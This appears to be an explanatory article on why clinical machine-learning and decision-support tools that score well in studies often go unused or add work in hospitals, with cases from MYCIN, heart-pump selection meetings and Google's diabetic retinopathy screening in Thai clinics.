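# Why clinical machine-learning tools that do well in studies disrupt real clinical work

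## Clinical decision tools and how they are tested

A clinical decision support tool, or decision tool, is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a treatment suggestion or a forecast for a particular patient. The earliest, from the 1970s, used rules written by specialists or tables of how often each symptom occurs with each disease. Most recent ones use machine learning. A program fits a statistical model to thousands of past records or images, and the hospital applies that model to new patients. Several tools of both generations have matched or outperformed doctors in studies, but some of these went unused once installed, slowed staff down or gave them more to do. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about what the accuracy figures mean and what kind of study produced them.

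*Meeting the Moment*, a paper from the US National Academy of Medicine, lists three jobs for decision tools: diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. A diagnostic tool identifies what the patient has. A treatment tool might propose an antibiotic and a dose. A prognostic tool estimates, for example, the chance that a patient will die in hospital or come back within a month. These jobs overlap in practice, since a warning that a patient may soon develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is a forecast meant to prompt earlier treatment. A forecast helps only if someone can act on it, but Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) complain in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* that many researchers choose what to predict based on what the hospital's databases happen to contain.

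Most hospitals now store patients' data and place orders in one piece of software, the electronic health record. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found five ways of presenting a prediction to clinicians through it. A pop-up alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. A score can appear on a chart or dashboard, where it interrupts nobody but is easy to miss. A worklist ranks the patients at highest risk. An alert may also open a ready-made set of orders, or the system may page a team to the bedside. Older tools were separate programs into which a doctor typed the patient's details, and some prognostic models were never software. Wyatt and Altman (1995), in *Prognostic models*, expected doctors to use a printed decision tree more often than a model that required them to enter data into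 a computer.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag. To judge how likely an alert is to be right, a nurse needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on how common the condition is.

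Take 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, and a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. The tool catches 40 of them but also flags a tenth of the 950 others, which makes 95 false alerts. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%. If only 10 of the 1,000 were ill, the same tool would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the value would drop to about 7%. In a research dataset where half the patients were ill, it would be 89%. The value changes only because the share of patients who are ill changes. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here either, because the tool classifies 895 of the original 1,000 patients correctly, while a tool that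 never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly.

The same arithmetic affects real tools. *Analysis of a failed clinical decision support system* describes an alert for congestive heart failure with a sensitivity of 0.79, almost the same as in the example, and a positive predictive value of 0.11, which means about eight in nine alerts were wrong. Physicians did not respond to the first alert for 63% of patients, and the hospital eventually withdrew the system.

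Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms, so each threshold has its own sensitivity and specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers like it because they can compare models without choosing a threshold. Because it isn't tied to a threshold, a ward can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect or how many of them will be false.

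Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. In Wyatt and Altman's example, a model that gives a group of patients a 40% risk of death is well calibrated for that group if 40% of them die. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every risk that a well-calibrated model predicts would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but every prediction would be half what it should be. This error matters a great deal to a doctor who is weighing the predicted risk against the dangers of an operation.

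### The kinds of study

The easiest test to run is retrospective validation, in which researchers check a model's outputs against past records with known outcomes. The records may come from the hospital that supplied the training data (internal validation) or from somewhere else (external validation). External validation is much more informative but much less common. Deng and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 1% of 10,462 algorithms had been externally validated, while Amusa and colleagues cite a review that puts the share for clinical prediction models at about 10%. Neither kind of validation involves clinicians using the model. Finished records also contain everything that was eventually entered, including results that may have arrived hours after the decision. Deng and colleagues point out that no study of old records can establish whether the data will be available at the bedside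 in time or whether anyone will act on the prediction.

In a design study, doctors or nurses leave their daily work to use a prototype or finished tool on a task the researchers have chosen, usually with invented or past cases. The researchers can watch people read the output, misread it, disagree with it or change their minds, but they cannot observe the rest of the job. The participant has one case, already summarised, and no one else waiting. She did not have to remember that the tool existed or find a free computer, and no patient will suffer if she is wrong.

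In silent running, also called shadow testing, the hospital connects the tool to live data but hides its output from the staff who treat the patients. Researchers learn whether the data feed works, how well the model performs on current patients and how many alerts it would have raised. Hiding the output also makes accuracy easier to measure, because when staff respond to an alert, good treatment may prevent the predicted event and make a useful warning look false. But silent running leaves out every human response to the tool, so it misses most of the ways the tool could disturb the workflow, meaning the order, place, timing and division of labour in which clinical work is done.

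In a pilot, a few wards or clinics use the tool in the care of real patients. This is the first stage at which the tool can take up anyone's time. But pilots tend to be short and to take place where someone is keen on the project. The tool's developers are often on hand to fix it or do some of the work themselves. If there is no proper comparison group, it is hard to know what would have happened without the tool.

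In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, clinicians or wards get the tool, and researchers measure the difference. Wyatt and Altman thought such trials were as necessary for prognostic models as for drugs, but warned of three ways the results can mislead. Doctors may improve because a form makes them collect the facts in order (the checklist effect) or because someone is watching them (the Hawthorne effect), and the comparison group may pick up habits from colleagues who have the tool (contamination). Even a trial that avoids these problems doesn't show what happens after the research staff leave, and it covers only the hospitals that took part. Trials are also scarce. A 2024 review that Deng and colleagues cite found 86 trials of clinical machine-learning systems, mostly at single centres and mostly measuring diagnostic performance instead of benefit to patients. There is disagreement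 about how well any of these studies predicts what happens after a tool is installed.

### From Leeds to "Godot"

Diagnostic programs performed differently in studies and on wards long before machine learning. In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built a program that estimated the probability of each of several diseases from the symptoms of a patient with acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities given evidence. During 1971 they ran it silently on 304 emergency patients, and it picked the right disease in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw the patient. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports that when eight British hospitals gave the program to their junior doctors, the accuracy of the first doctor's diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%,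 and the share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Those are large gains, but it is unclear how much of them came from the computer. Its top diagnosis was right in only 68.2% of the cases for which anyone ran it. Doctors ran it themselves for 44.5% of eligible patients, and a research assistant ran it for another 29.6%. Doctors who got a structured paper form and no computer improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, more than half of the improvement among those who had both. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested an abdominal-pain program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right 48 to 59% of the time and the clinicians 65%, and he concluded that programs based on Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing such pain.

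MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that chose antibiotics by following about 450 rules, did well in testing but was never used on a ward. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave ten difficult past cases of meningitis to the program and to Stanford doctors, then asked eight outside specialists to rate the prescriptions without telling them that one prescriber was a computer. The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and on average 55.5% of those from five faculty specialists, the best of whom trailed MYCIN by two ratings out of 80. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders explain that they had meant to test it on a ward but instead shelved its knowledge of infections in 1978. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building, and the program ran only on machines that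 hospitals did not own. The builders had assumed that a real need and high performance would be enough, but came to think this naive, writing that "Acceptability is different from high performance." For a later program, ONCOCIN, they tried having the doctor state a plan first, with the computer interrupting only if the plan was significantly worse than its own.

By 1995 the complaint was common. Wyatt and Altman observed that researchers published hundreds of prognostic models a year but doctors routinely used very few. They mainly blamed the models: doctors had no reason to believe the predictions, could not always get the data in time, and had seldom seen evidence that a model worked on other people's patients or improved anyone's care. Poor uptake might therefore have been healthy scepticism. Ten years later, *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*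 (Garg, Adhikari and McDonald, 2005) reviewed 100 trials. In an accompanying editorial, "Still Waiting for Godot", Robert Wears and Marc Berg wrote that "grading oneself" was the only factor consistently associated with good evaluations, according to a New York Times report, *Doctors' Journal Says Computing Is No Panacea* (2005). De Dombal, for example, was an author of the 1986 study of his own program. Wears told the newspaper that such systems were "as much experiments as they are solutions". David Bates, a Harvard professor and medical director for clinical and quality analysis in information systems at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group, agreed that careful planning was needed but feared that readers would dismiss the technology altogether.

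### Three meanings of failure

When people say that a tool failed in practice, they may mean that clinicians did not use it, as happened with MYCIN, or that it added work or delay. Usage counts are enough to show the first problem, but a tool can add work even when clinicians use it every day and like it. In the survey after the eight-hospital study, 94.3% of the doctors who replied wanted the abdominal-pain system more widely available, while 30.3% called it time-consuming when they were busy. Detecting this kind of failure requires measuring staff time, which researchers do not need to do to assess accuracy.

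Disappointing results may also mean that clinicians used the tool and care did not improve, but this evidence is harder to interpret. Contemporary OB/GYN's *A cold, hard look at the paperless medical practice* reports that Garg and colleagues found better performance by practitioners in 62 of 97 trials, but better outcomes for patients in only 7 of 52. Some tools may have changed what doctors did without helping patients, but part of the difference surely reflects how hard outcomes are to measure, and a trial can miss a real benefit. Adams and colleagues followed 16,737 patients and saw deaths fall from 1.20% to 0.92%, a relative drop of more than a fifth, yet could not rule out chance.

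There is no agreement on whether most decision tools have failed in any of these senses, or on why some have. One explanation is that the tools are absent where and when clinicians make decisions. Another is that they create work, such as entering data and answering false alarms, that nobody planned or staffed for. Critics of the studies argue that the tools were never as accurate as they appeared, so clinicians who ignored them were often right to do so. Others accept that the models are accurate but argue that clinicians use them badly, taking the advice when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right. A final view is that a few notorious cases have given a false picture, and that many tools get no coverage because they work well.

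## First view: tools are missing where decisions are made

A decision tool can be accurate and easy to use but still have no effect on decisions if it runs on a computer that the decision-maker never looks at. People who hold this view say most tools have poor contextual fit, meaning they do not match the time, place, people and pressures of the work they are meant to help with.

The most detailed case for this view comes from Qian Yang, John Zimmerman and Aaron Steinfeld, who worked on human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. They studied the decision whether to give someone with end-stage heart failure a ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that does part of the heart's work. Many of these patients cannot have a transplant, so the pump is their only chance of living longer. A forecast of survival ought to be especially useful for this decision, because many patients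 who receive the pump die soon after the operation.

Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman argue in *Unremarkable AI* (2019) that designers usually picture a clinician who notices she needs help, goes to a program separate from the electronic health record, and wants and trusts its output. MYCIN, with its long typed consultations, fits that description well. "They all assume you know you need help," Zimmerman says in Spice's university news article, *CMU Researchers Make Transformational AI Seem "Unremarkable"* (2019).

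### How doctors chose patients for heart pumps

In a field study of three implant programmes, published in 2016, the group found that clinicians did not behave this way. The clinicians felt no need for help, so they had no reason to consult software. They regarded most patients as textbook cases, in which treatment escalates in a standard order and the team takes up each consideration at its proper stage. Early deaths were common, so the doctors' confidence is poor evidence that they were choosing well, but the deaths don't prove that they were choosing badly, since these patients were already dying.

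The clinicians also rarely had a computer screen in front of them when they made decisions. They discussed patients on ward rounds, in corridors and in meetings of the whole pump team.

Rank was another obstacle. Cardiologists and surgeons decided who got a pump, which cases counted as difficult and which ones the whole team would discuss. Nurse practitioners, social workers and pump coordinators, whom Yang and colleagues call mid-level clinicians, used the computers. The person making a decision was almost never the one at the keyboard, so a forecast inside the health record would mostly have reached staff who had no power to act on it. Even a senior doctor who saw the forecast would have trusted a colleague's suggestion much more.

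This is good evidence about the three programmes, because a more accurate model or a clearer display would not have changed who was sitting at the computer. It is weaker evidence about decision tools in general. Yang and colleagues write that almost all such tools have failed in practice over 30 years, and that healthcare researchers mainly blame a lack of attention to users and their work rather than poor technical performance. But Wyatt and Altman's 1995 paper, which Yang and colleagues cite for how rarely clinicians use these tools, put most of the blame on the models. The heart-pump decision is also unusual because a group of senior specialists makes it slowly and mostly by talking, whereas a radiologist reading scans is at a computer all day.

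### Unremarkable computing

The Carnegie Mellon group looked for a remedy in a study of family homes. In *Unremarkable Computing* (2002), Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues asked how technology could become "invisible in use", a goal that the computer scientist Mark Weiser had set for the field. Over a year, one of them took part in the lives of five households, usually for several weeks each, and noticed how much depended on routines that nobody talked about.

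Two neighbours, whom the researchers call Christine and Louise, walked to their children's school together at three o'clock. Whoever was ready first knocked on the other's door and set off without waiting for an answer. One afternoon Louise knocked, and Christine half opened the door, said nothing, went back to what she was doing and then caught up with Louise in the street. At most other times both would have been rude, but at three o'clock on a school day the knock meant only that Louise was leaving, and the half-open door meant that Christine had heard. On another day they came out at the same time and neither knocked, though they had never discussed the arrangement.

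In another house, a translator was working downstairs at seven in the morning when her child's alarm clock went off. The researcher beside her wrote it down, but she kept typing without reacting. A little later she went to the stairs and called the children. She had presumably heard the alarm, which the family relied on, but it was too routine to mention. She might well have said something if it had not rung.

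Tolmie and colleagues concluded that many designers had misunderstood Weiser and were trying to make devices smaller, quieter or easier to overlook. An alarm clock is none of these things, but it still becomes unremarkable because of the way people use it. The researchers therefore argued that designers should begin with what people are trying to do. A door that recorded every caller's name would not have helped Christine and Louise. They also warned that software built to support a routine can disrupt it by drawing attention to it.

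Zimmerman made a comparison to electricity, which he said is "completely unremarkable until you don't have it." He and his colleagues called a tool "unremarkable AI" if it fits into an existing routine and people notice it only when it might add something to the decision.

### The slide in the meeting

Yang and colleagues wanted senior doctors to see the forecast during their ordinary work, without having to look for it. They also wanted the forecast to slow doctors down only when necessary, so doctors could easily ignore it in a textbook case but would notice it when it conflicted with their own view.

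The first goal led the researchers to the team's decision meeting. Most of the people involved in a case attend, they are still making up their minds, and a computer is already running. US law requires pump centres to take a multidisciplinary approach to care, so such meetings are common. Organ transplant teams hold similar meetings, so the researchers hoped the same design could work for other decisions.

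Before each meeting, someone has to gather the patients' data. The researchers proposed a program that would do this automatically, taking the data from the health record and filling in a set of slides for the team to project or print. Staff would not have to enter anything for the model, and they would have less paperwork, which they wanted. Each patient's summary slide had test results in the centre, with personal details and links to social and financial evaluations on the left. A small line chart in the top right corner, beside a summary of the patient's history, showed the predicted chance of survival. The slide also listed the most likely causes of death, such as kidney failure or failure of the right side of the heart.

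Suppose a cardiologist proposes a pump for a patient, and the chart shows good odds of survival. Nobody needs to mention the forecast, and the meeting continues as usual. Yang and colleagues thought that clinicians who kept seeing the forecast match their own judgment would gradually come to trust it. Now suppose the chart predicts that the patient will die within weeks. Everyone in the room can see the conflict, so the cardiologist is under some pressure to explain the proposal aloud. A nurse or junior doctor who already had doubts can point at the chart, which is much easier than claiming to know better than a surgeon.

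This idea is appealing because it does not depend on the senior doctor trusting the model. He only has to answer a colleague's question, and the field study had found that doctors listened to colleagues. Yang and colleagues described these effects as speculation, though, and the part about trust has a weakness. If most cases are textbook ones, even a mediocre model will agree with the doctors most of the time. A long run of agreement on easy patients is therefore weak evidence that they should believe the model on the hard ones, the only ones where they are supposed to pay attention to it.

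### What three hospitals made of it

The researchers had hoped to watch the slides in use during a real decision. None of the hospitals would let them show slides about patients awaiting a decision, because the forecast might influence a life-and-death choice. Regulations and hospital policies also kept real patients' data out of the design, so two clinicians helping the project, a cardiologist and a nurse practitioner, had to invent patients. They found it so hard to make up dozens of plausible test results that they combined pieces of their own former cases and disguised them.

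The assessment took place at three American hospitals, two of which had been in the earlier field study. The smallest implanted about 40 pumps a year and the largest more than 100. Yang and colleagues interviewed nine senior cardiologists or surgeons and eight mid-level clinicians, each for at least an hour. At Hospitals A and C, a senior doctor who had agreed to help presented an invented case at the team's meeting, with the chart on the slide. Hospital B did not allow the researchers into its meeting, so they did only interviews there.

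All three hospitals held a weekly meeting that staff of every rank attended. The researchers concluded that putting the forecast on the slides would meet the first goal, because most of the clinicians involved in a decision would see it. But some meeting rooms suited this better than others. At Hospital A, people sat in order of rank around a 40-seat table with a low-resolution projector at one end. Most sat too far away to read the screen and used bulky printouts, and only those near the head of the table spoke. Junior staff there would have struggled to see a small chart in the corner of a slide, let alone use it to challenge a surgeon. Hospital C had a large projector, a nurse practitioner who pulled up records as people talked, and a vote after every case.

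The meetings also differed in how much they mattered. At Hospital B, senior doctors led decisions both in and outside the meeting, and nobody voted. A slide shown at the meeting comes too late if the surgeons have already decided the case. The doctors at Hospital B did research on risk models for heart pumps, yet called their own use of such models "very minimalist".

No one interviewed objected to having a forecast in the meeting. Some senior doctors liked the idea of an "occasional recalibration". One said that a model draws on thousands of cases, whereas "I'm looking at 100 and overweighting the last three I saw." Another admitted that it was hard to be objective about a patient one liked, particularly when refusing the pump usually meant the patient would die. But these were polite reactions to a drawing, and Yang told Spice that while the mid-level staff "loved this", the physicians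 were less enthusiastic and remained sceptical of decision tools in general.

The mid-level clinicians had practical reasons for liking the tool. At Hospitals A and B, staff with little or no medical training put the meeting materials together. They were afraid to leave out anything that might be important, and the doctors complained of having to search through irrelevant data. A program that produced decent slides would have pleased everyone, even without a forecast, so it is hard to know how much of the enthusiasm was for the model rather than the help with slides.

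Mid-level clinicians also wanted to be heard. They told the researchers that cardiologists had incentives to implant more pumps, and in sicker patients. The mid-level clinicians looked after the people for whom the operation had been a mistake, and they often argued that the team should let a patient die. This was hard to argue to a surgeon offering a small chance of life, and some had gradually stopped taking part in the decisions. One nurse practitioner wanted something visual that would make the team "slow down a bit here".

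The chart probably would not have done this for the mid-levels. It forecast survival, and their objections were mostly about patients' quality of life after surgery. A nurse might have worried most about a patient who was likely to survive for a long time in a miserable state, and in that case the chart would have supported the surgeon's side. Yang and colleagues noticed that a forecast of quality of life could give the mid-levels more say, but the design they showed did not include one.

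The researchers also interviewed six doctors from other fields, including orthopaedics, obstetrics and children's surgery, who said that teams in many specialties hold similar meetings, such as the tumour boards that discuss cancer patients. But the researchers had found these six by asking the pump clinicians which other fields held decision meetings. We can conclude from the interviews that such a slide could be shown in other meetings, but we can learn little about how common those meetings are or whether the slide would help.

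### Hospital C's year with a real model

Hospital C had already tried something similar with a real model and real patients. Its cardiologists had picked a model that, according to Yang and colleagues, researchers had validated nationally through five randomised trials. A nurse practitioner typed in the data for every patient to be discussed, and the team saw the prediction in the meeting. The team stopped using the model after a year because two recent journal articles had reported that the models were "horribly mis-calibrated". One clinician complained about typing everything in to get a number that was "not that helpful". The hospital's record system contained four more models for predicting how patients would do after an implant, including one for the chance of depression. Nobody ever used them, because they also required someone to enter all of the patient's data by hand.

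Yang and colleagues do not name the abandoned model, but other research on heart pumps makes the complaint easy to believe. *Association of global and disease-specific health status with outcomes* reviews the record of the HeartMate II Risk Score, one of the most common tools for judging a patient's risk before an implant, which was developed from clinical trial data. Its c-statistic, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was only 0.56 for deaths within 90 days among 201 patients at Columbia University Medical Center. It was 0.70 among 269 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital and 0.57 in a large registry of pump recipients. These figures measure how well the score ranks patients, whereas Hospital C's complaint was about calibration, but a score that ranks patients this poorly would help little in choosing between them.

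Hospital C does not fit well with the view that tools fail because they are missing from the decision. For a year the forecast was in the right meeting, in front of the right people, and the senior doctors had chosen it themselves. They still dropped it, so a place in the meeting is not enough to keep a forecast in use. The automatic slides would have answered part of the complaint by removing the typing, but the number they displayed would still have been badly calibrated. We can't tell whether the cardiologists would have put up with the typing for a forecast they believed.

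It also casts doubt on what clinicians said would persuade them. When people at the three hospitals learned that nobody had validated the model behind the slides in clinical trials, some told the researchers they were wasting their time, and one compared the forecast to "looking at a crystal ball". They wanted trials, publication in a good journal and validation on their own hospital's patients. According to Yang and colleagues, Hospital C's model had the support of clinical trials, but it still failed. Local validation seems the wisest of the three requests, given how much the HeartMate II figures varied between hospitals.

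### What the forecast meant

Yang and colleagues showed everyone the same two invented patients and forecasts, but people drew opposite conclusions. Some thought the poor odds made a pump futile. Others said "We still have a chance" and wanted to operate at once, before the patient got worse. A few considered the chart meaningless because they thought every candidate for a pump would have one like it.

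This is a serious problem for the second goal. A disagreement between the forecast and the doctors can only slow the meeting down if people can tell which decision the forecast supports, and a survival curve doesn't show that. If a patient has poor odds with a pump, the sensible choice depends on how long she would live without one and how she feels about a short life with one. Two surgeons who want opposite things could both read the forecast on the slide as support for their view.

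Many clinicians also wanted to know what was causing the risk so that they could treat it before operating. Most predictive models cannot show this. Yang and colleagues point out that people carrying umbrellas can help predict rain, but taking the umbrellas away won't stop it. Similarly, a drug that doctors give only to the sickest patients may predict death, but stopping it could make those patients worse. When asked, the clinicians agreed that the difference between predicting and causing was "absolutely important", but they seemed to assume that any decent statistical model would show only causes. A chart designed to attract as little attention as possible has no room to correct that assumption.

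The clinicians were used to finding causes by intervening. For example, when both sides of a patient's heart are failing, they need to know whether the left side is causing the trouble on the right, because the pump being considered supports only the left. The cardiologists try various drugs for the left side and watch how the right side responds. A forecast from past records seemed static to them by comparison, and one manager asked whether it described what would happen "despite our best efforts".

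The forecast's start date was also confusing. For one invented patient, the slide gave a life expectancy of 21 days if the surgeons implanted the pump now. But no team operates on the day of the meeting, and the patient's condition would change before surgery. One clinician asked whether the 21 days started today and whether, if the patient would die that soon after an implant, they could "just wait". A forecast needs a starting point, but the people in the meeting are often deciding whether to act next week or next month.

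Some objected to any prediction about one person, and thought it unethical to apply population statistics to an individual. The cardiologist who had helped invent the cases suggested presenting the number as what had happened to 100 similar patients. He expected colleagues to "try to prove you wrong" if the slide called it a projection. They would probably have accepted his wording more readily, although it describes much the same calculation.

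The surgeons also worried about how their teams would be rated, a concern that no forecast could have settled. Insurers and Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, rate surgical teams by their observed-to-expected mortality ratio, which is the number of patients who died divided by the number a risk model expected to die. If the model expects 10 deaths and 12 patients die, the ratio is 1.2, which is worse than expected. In principle the calculation is fair to teams that operate on very sick people, because each such patient adds more to the expected deaths. The surgeons evidently did not think this protected them enough. They described a high-risk implant as taking on a debt, and one said that if such a patient did badly, "we cannot take on the next 10 patients like him" until some safer operations had brought the rating back up.

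A surgeon in that position may refuse a patient who looks like a reasonable candidate on the chart, and may not want to explain why in front of the whole team. A prediction can also become very prominent once something depends on it. For certain other heart operations, an official risk model already determines a team's rating, and surgeons told the researchers that their meetings had come to revolve around the model. Japan has gone further with the pumps themselves. *Real-World Evaluation of a Nationally Mandated Risk Stratification Tool* (2026) describes J-MACS, a compulsory score used to select patients for a permanent pump. Doctors generally do not consider patients the score classes as high risk. A forecast with that much authority would be hard to overlook wherever it appeared on the slide, but whether tools should reshape clinical routines to this extent is a separate question.

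### What remained untested

Yang and colleagues wanted to find out whether clinicians would ignore the forecast when it agreed with them and slow down when it did not, but they could not test this because the forecasts were mock-ups and the patients were invented. The cases were met with "a long, awkward silence". The clinicians explained that they could not judge somebody they had never seen or talked to, and one surgeon pointed out that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a healthier one who lacks the will. Since the clinicians had not formed a real judgement of their own, the forecast could not conflict with it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe a circular problem in which clinicians cannot assess a design without a validated model and nobody can validate the model in practice without a design.

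Even with a working model, a single meeting could not have shown whether the chart would become unremarkable. In the households Tolmie studied, things became unremarkable because people had lived with them for months or years. A chart is a novelty the first time it appears in a meeting, and the teams at Hospitals A and C spent their time asking where the numbers came from. Someone would have to keep the chart on the slides for a year and observe whether teams come to treat it as routine, and whether they still notice it when it matters.

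No such trial seems to have followed. The closest is a study of a different tool for the same decision, the HeartMate 3 Risk Score. In *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (2025), Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby followed the score from design into use at six American centres, through 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators between 2020 and 2024. The score estimates a patient's chance of surviving one and two years, with and without a pump. It is meant mainly for patients, and nurses show it to them when they explain the treatment.

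At first the doctors raised familiar objections. One doubted that physicians would find time to enter the data: "Do I sleep for two hours a day or do I do risk models?" But the same doctor thought the score might be very helpful if a coordinator entered the data and presented the result when the team reviewed the patient, which is close to what Yang and colleagues had designed. Others doubted the score's accuracy, even after a respected journal published a validation study in 2022. Most of them came to consider it accurate after hearing colleagues recommend it at conferences and using it for some months, though a few months is too short to check a forecast of survival at one or two years.

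The score fitted easily into the work of most centres. Nurses were already holding sessions with a printed or online decision aid from the same research group, and they added the score to those sessions. One coordinator said that it took two or three minutes and that the process was otherwise the same. Each centre could also decide where to fit it in. This is about the best evidence from real use for the first view, because the tool was added to an existing routine and staff hardly noticed the difference. But the evidence comes from interviews, mostly with people the project had recruited as its champions or advisers, and two of the three authors belong to the group that developed the decision aid. The researchers had considered a randomised trial, but the doctors told them it would be unethical to withhold the score from some patients. Without such a trial, the study cannot show whether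 the score improved anyone's decisions.

The problem of rank also affected how the score was used. Most of the doctors had wanted to give patients the results themselves, but they ran short of time and passed the job to the nurses. At one centre, the coordinator declined to tell patients their odds of survival because she thought it was outside her role, and the centre stopped using the score.

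## Second view: tools create work that nobody planned

Most centres could fit in the HeartMate 3 score because a nurse had two or three minutes to spend on it. Some researchers think that whether a tool helps or gets in the way depends largely on whether staff have such spare time. Someone has to collect the data the tool needs, deal with the cases it cannot handle and pass its output to a person who can act on it. The tool may also need a good camera or a fast internet connection, and staff have to agree on who responds to it. On this view, a study either provides these things or leaves out the parts of the job that require them. In the eight-hospital test of the abdominal-pain program, for example, a research assistant often ran the program when the doctors did not. Once the research staff leave, the ward's staff have to find the time, or patients face delays and extra journeys.

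Clinicians often raise this problem themselves. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) compared five reviews of what clinicians and others thought about decision tools, and found that disruption to workflow and extra workload were among the most common barriers. In a review of 48 primary care studies, extra workload was the greatest barrier. All 48 studies concerned rule-based tools, so machine learning did not create the problem. Researchers who watched people at work have better evidence, because it is hard to tell in an interview whether people who say they are too busy for a tool dislike it for some other reason.

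### A test on clear photographs

The main case comes from Thailand, where Google tried out a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand has had a free national screening programme since 2013. Staff photograph each eye without using drops to widen the pupil, and trained graders in each region decide whom to refer to an eye doctor (Limwattanayingyong et al., *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, 2020). MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 4.5 million of them and only 200 retinal specialists.

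Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the system on 25,326 photographs from this programme. A panel of international specialists supplied the correct answers. The system missed 3% of the cases serious enough to refer, while the human graders missed about a quarter (sensitivity of 0.97 against 0.74). Its specificity was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.98, but the results were a strong argument for installing it.

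But all 25,326 photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the study measured how well the system reads clear photographs. A clinic also needs a way to get clear photographs and a plan for patients whose photographs are unclear. Researchers often leave those patients out. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results.

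### One rejected photograph

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. Beede (2020), a researcher at Google, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team visited regularly over eight months.

Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and checked the pictures herself. She emailed the normal-looking ones to an eye doctor in batches of several weeks' worth, and usually got the results back within one or two weeks. If an eye looked abnormal, she might send the picture by instant message and hear back in a few days, or occasionally a few hours. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to judge how severe it was. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I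 don't know what to call it." The whole process could take up to ten weeks, while Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

Patients' photographs commonly came out slightly dark because the clinics often had poor lighting. After the nurse uploaded a picture over the internet, the system checked whether the quality was good enough. A dark area might hide a sign of disease, so the system could label the picture ungradable and give no diagnosis.

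The nurse can see the same picture and may be fairly sure that the eye is healthy. She takes another photograph, or tries to edit the first one, and uploads it again while other patients wait. The connection may be slow. At one clinic, where people had been waiting since six in the morning, a nurse complained that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". When things went well, nurses could photograph dozens of people in an hour.

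If the system rejected the new picture as ungradable too, the study's original rules required the nurse to refer the patient to a specialist, which meant going to a different clinic on another day. The patient might lose a day's pay or have no car to get there, and the specialist might find nothing wrong.

Under the old routine, an eye doctor would have received that dark photograph by email and might well have been able to read it. The patient would have waited longer for an answer, but she could have waited at home. With the new system, she needed an appointment instead of a few minutes of a specialist's time. Google's engineers had set the system to reject poor pictures so that its diagnoses would be accurate, but in these clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images.

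The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the appointment was unnecessary. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time and travel a referral could require. They had good reason to think that some of their patients were better off without the new technology, though to an outsider this could look like resistance to it.

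They also liked much about the system. Some hoped to learn from it, and several wanted to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said, which recalls the nurses in the heart-pump meetings. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients who had the disease could get a referral immediately.

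The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists would review each ungradable photograph, together with the patient's records, before anyone decided on a referral. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. It worked by returning the unclear photographs to the specialists, who had read them before the system was introduced. The tool could still save a lot of labour on the clear photographs, but less in total than the 2019 figures suggested.

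Google was studying its own product, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems. The fieldwork's weakness is that it does not establish how large they were. We know the share of images rejected, but not how many patients travelled for nothing or how much time nurses lost on retakes.

### Good accuracy in the same programme

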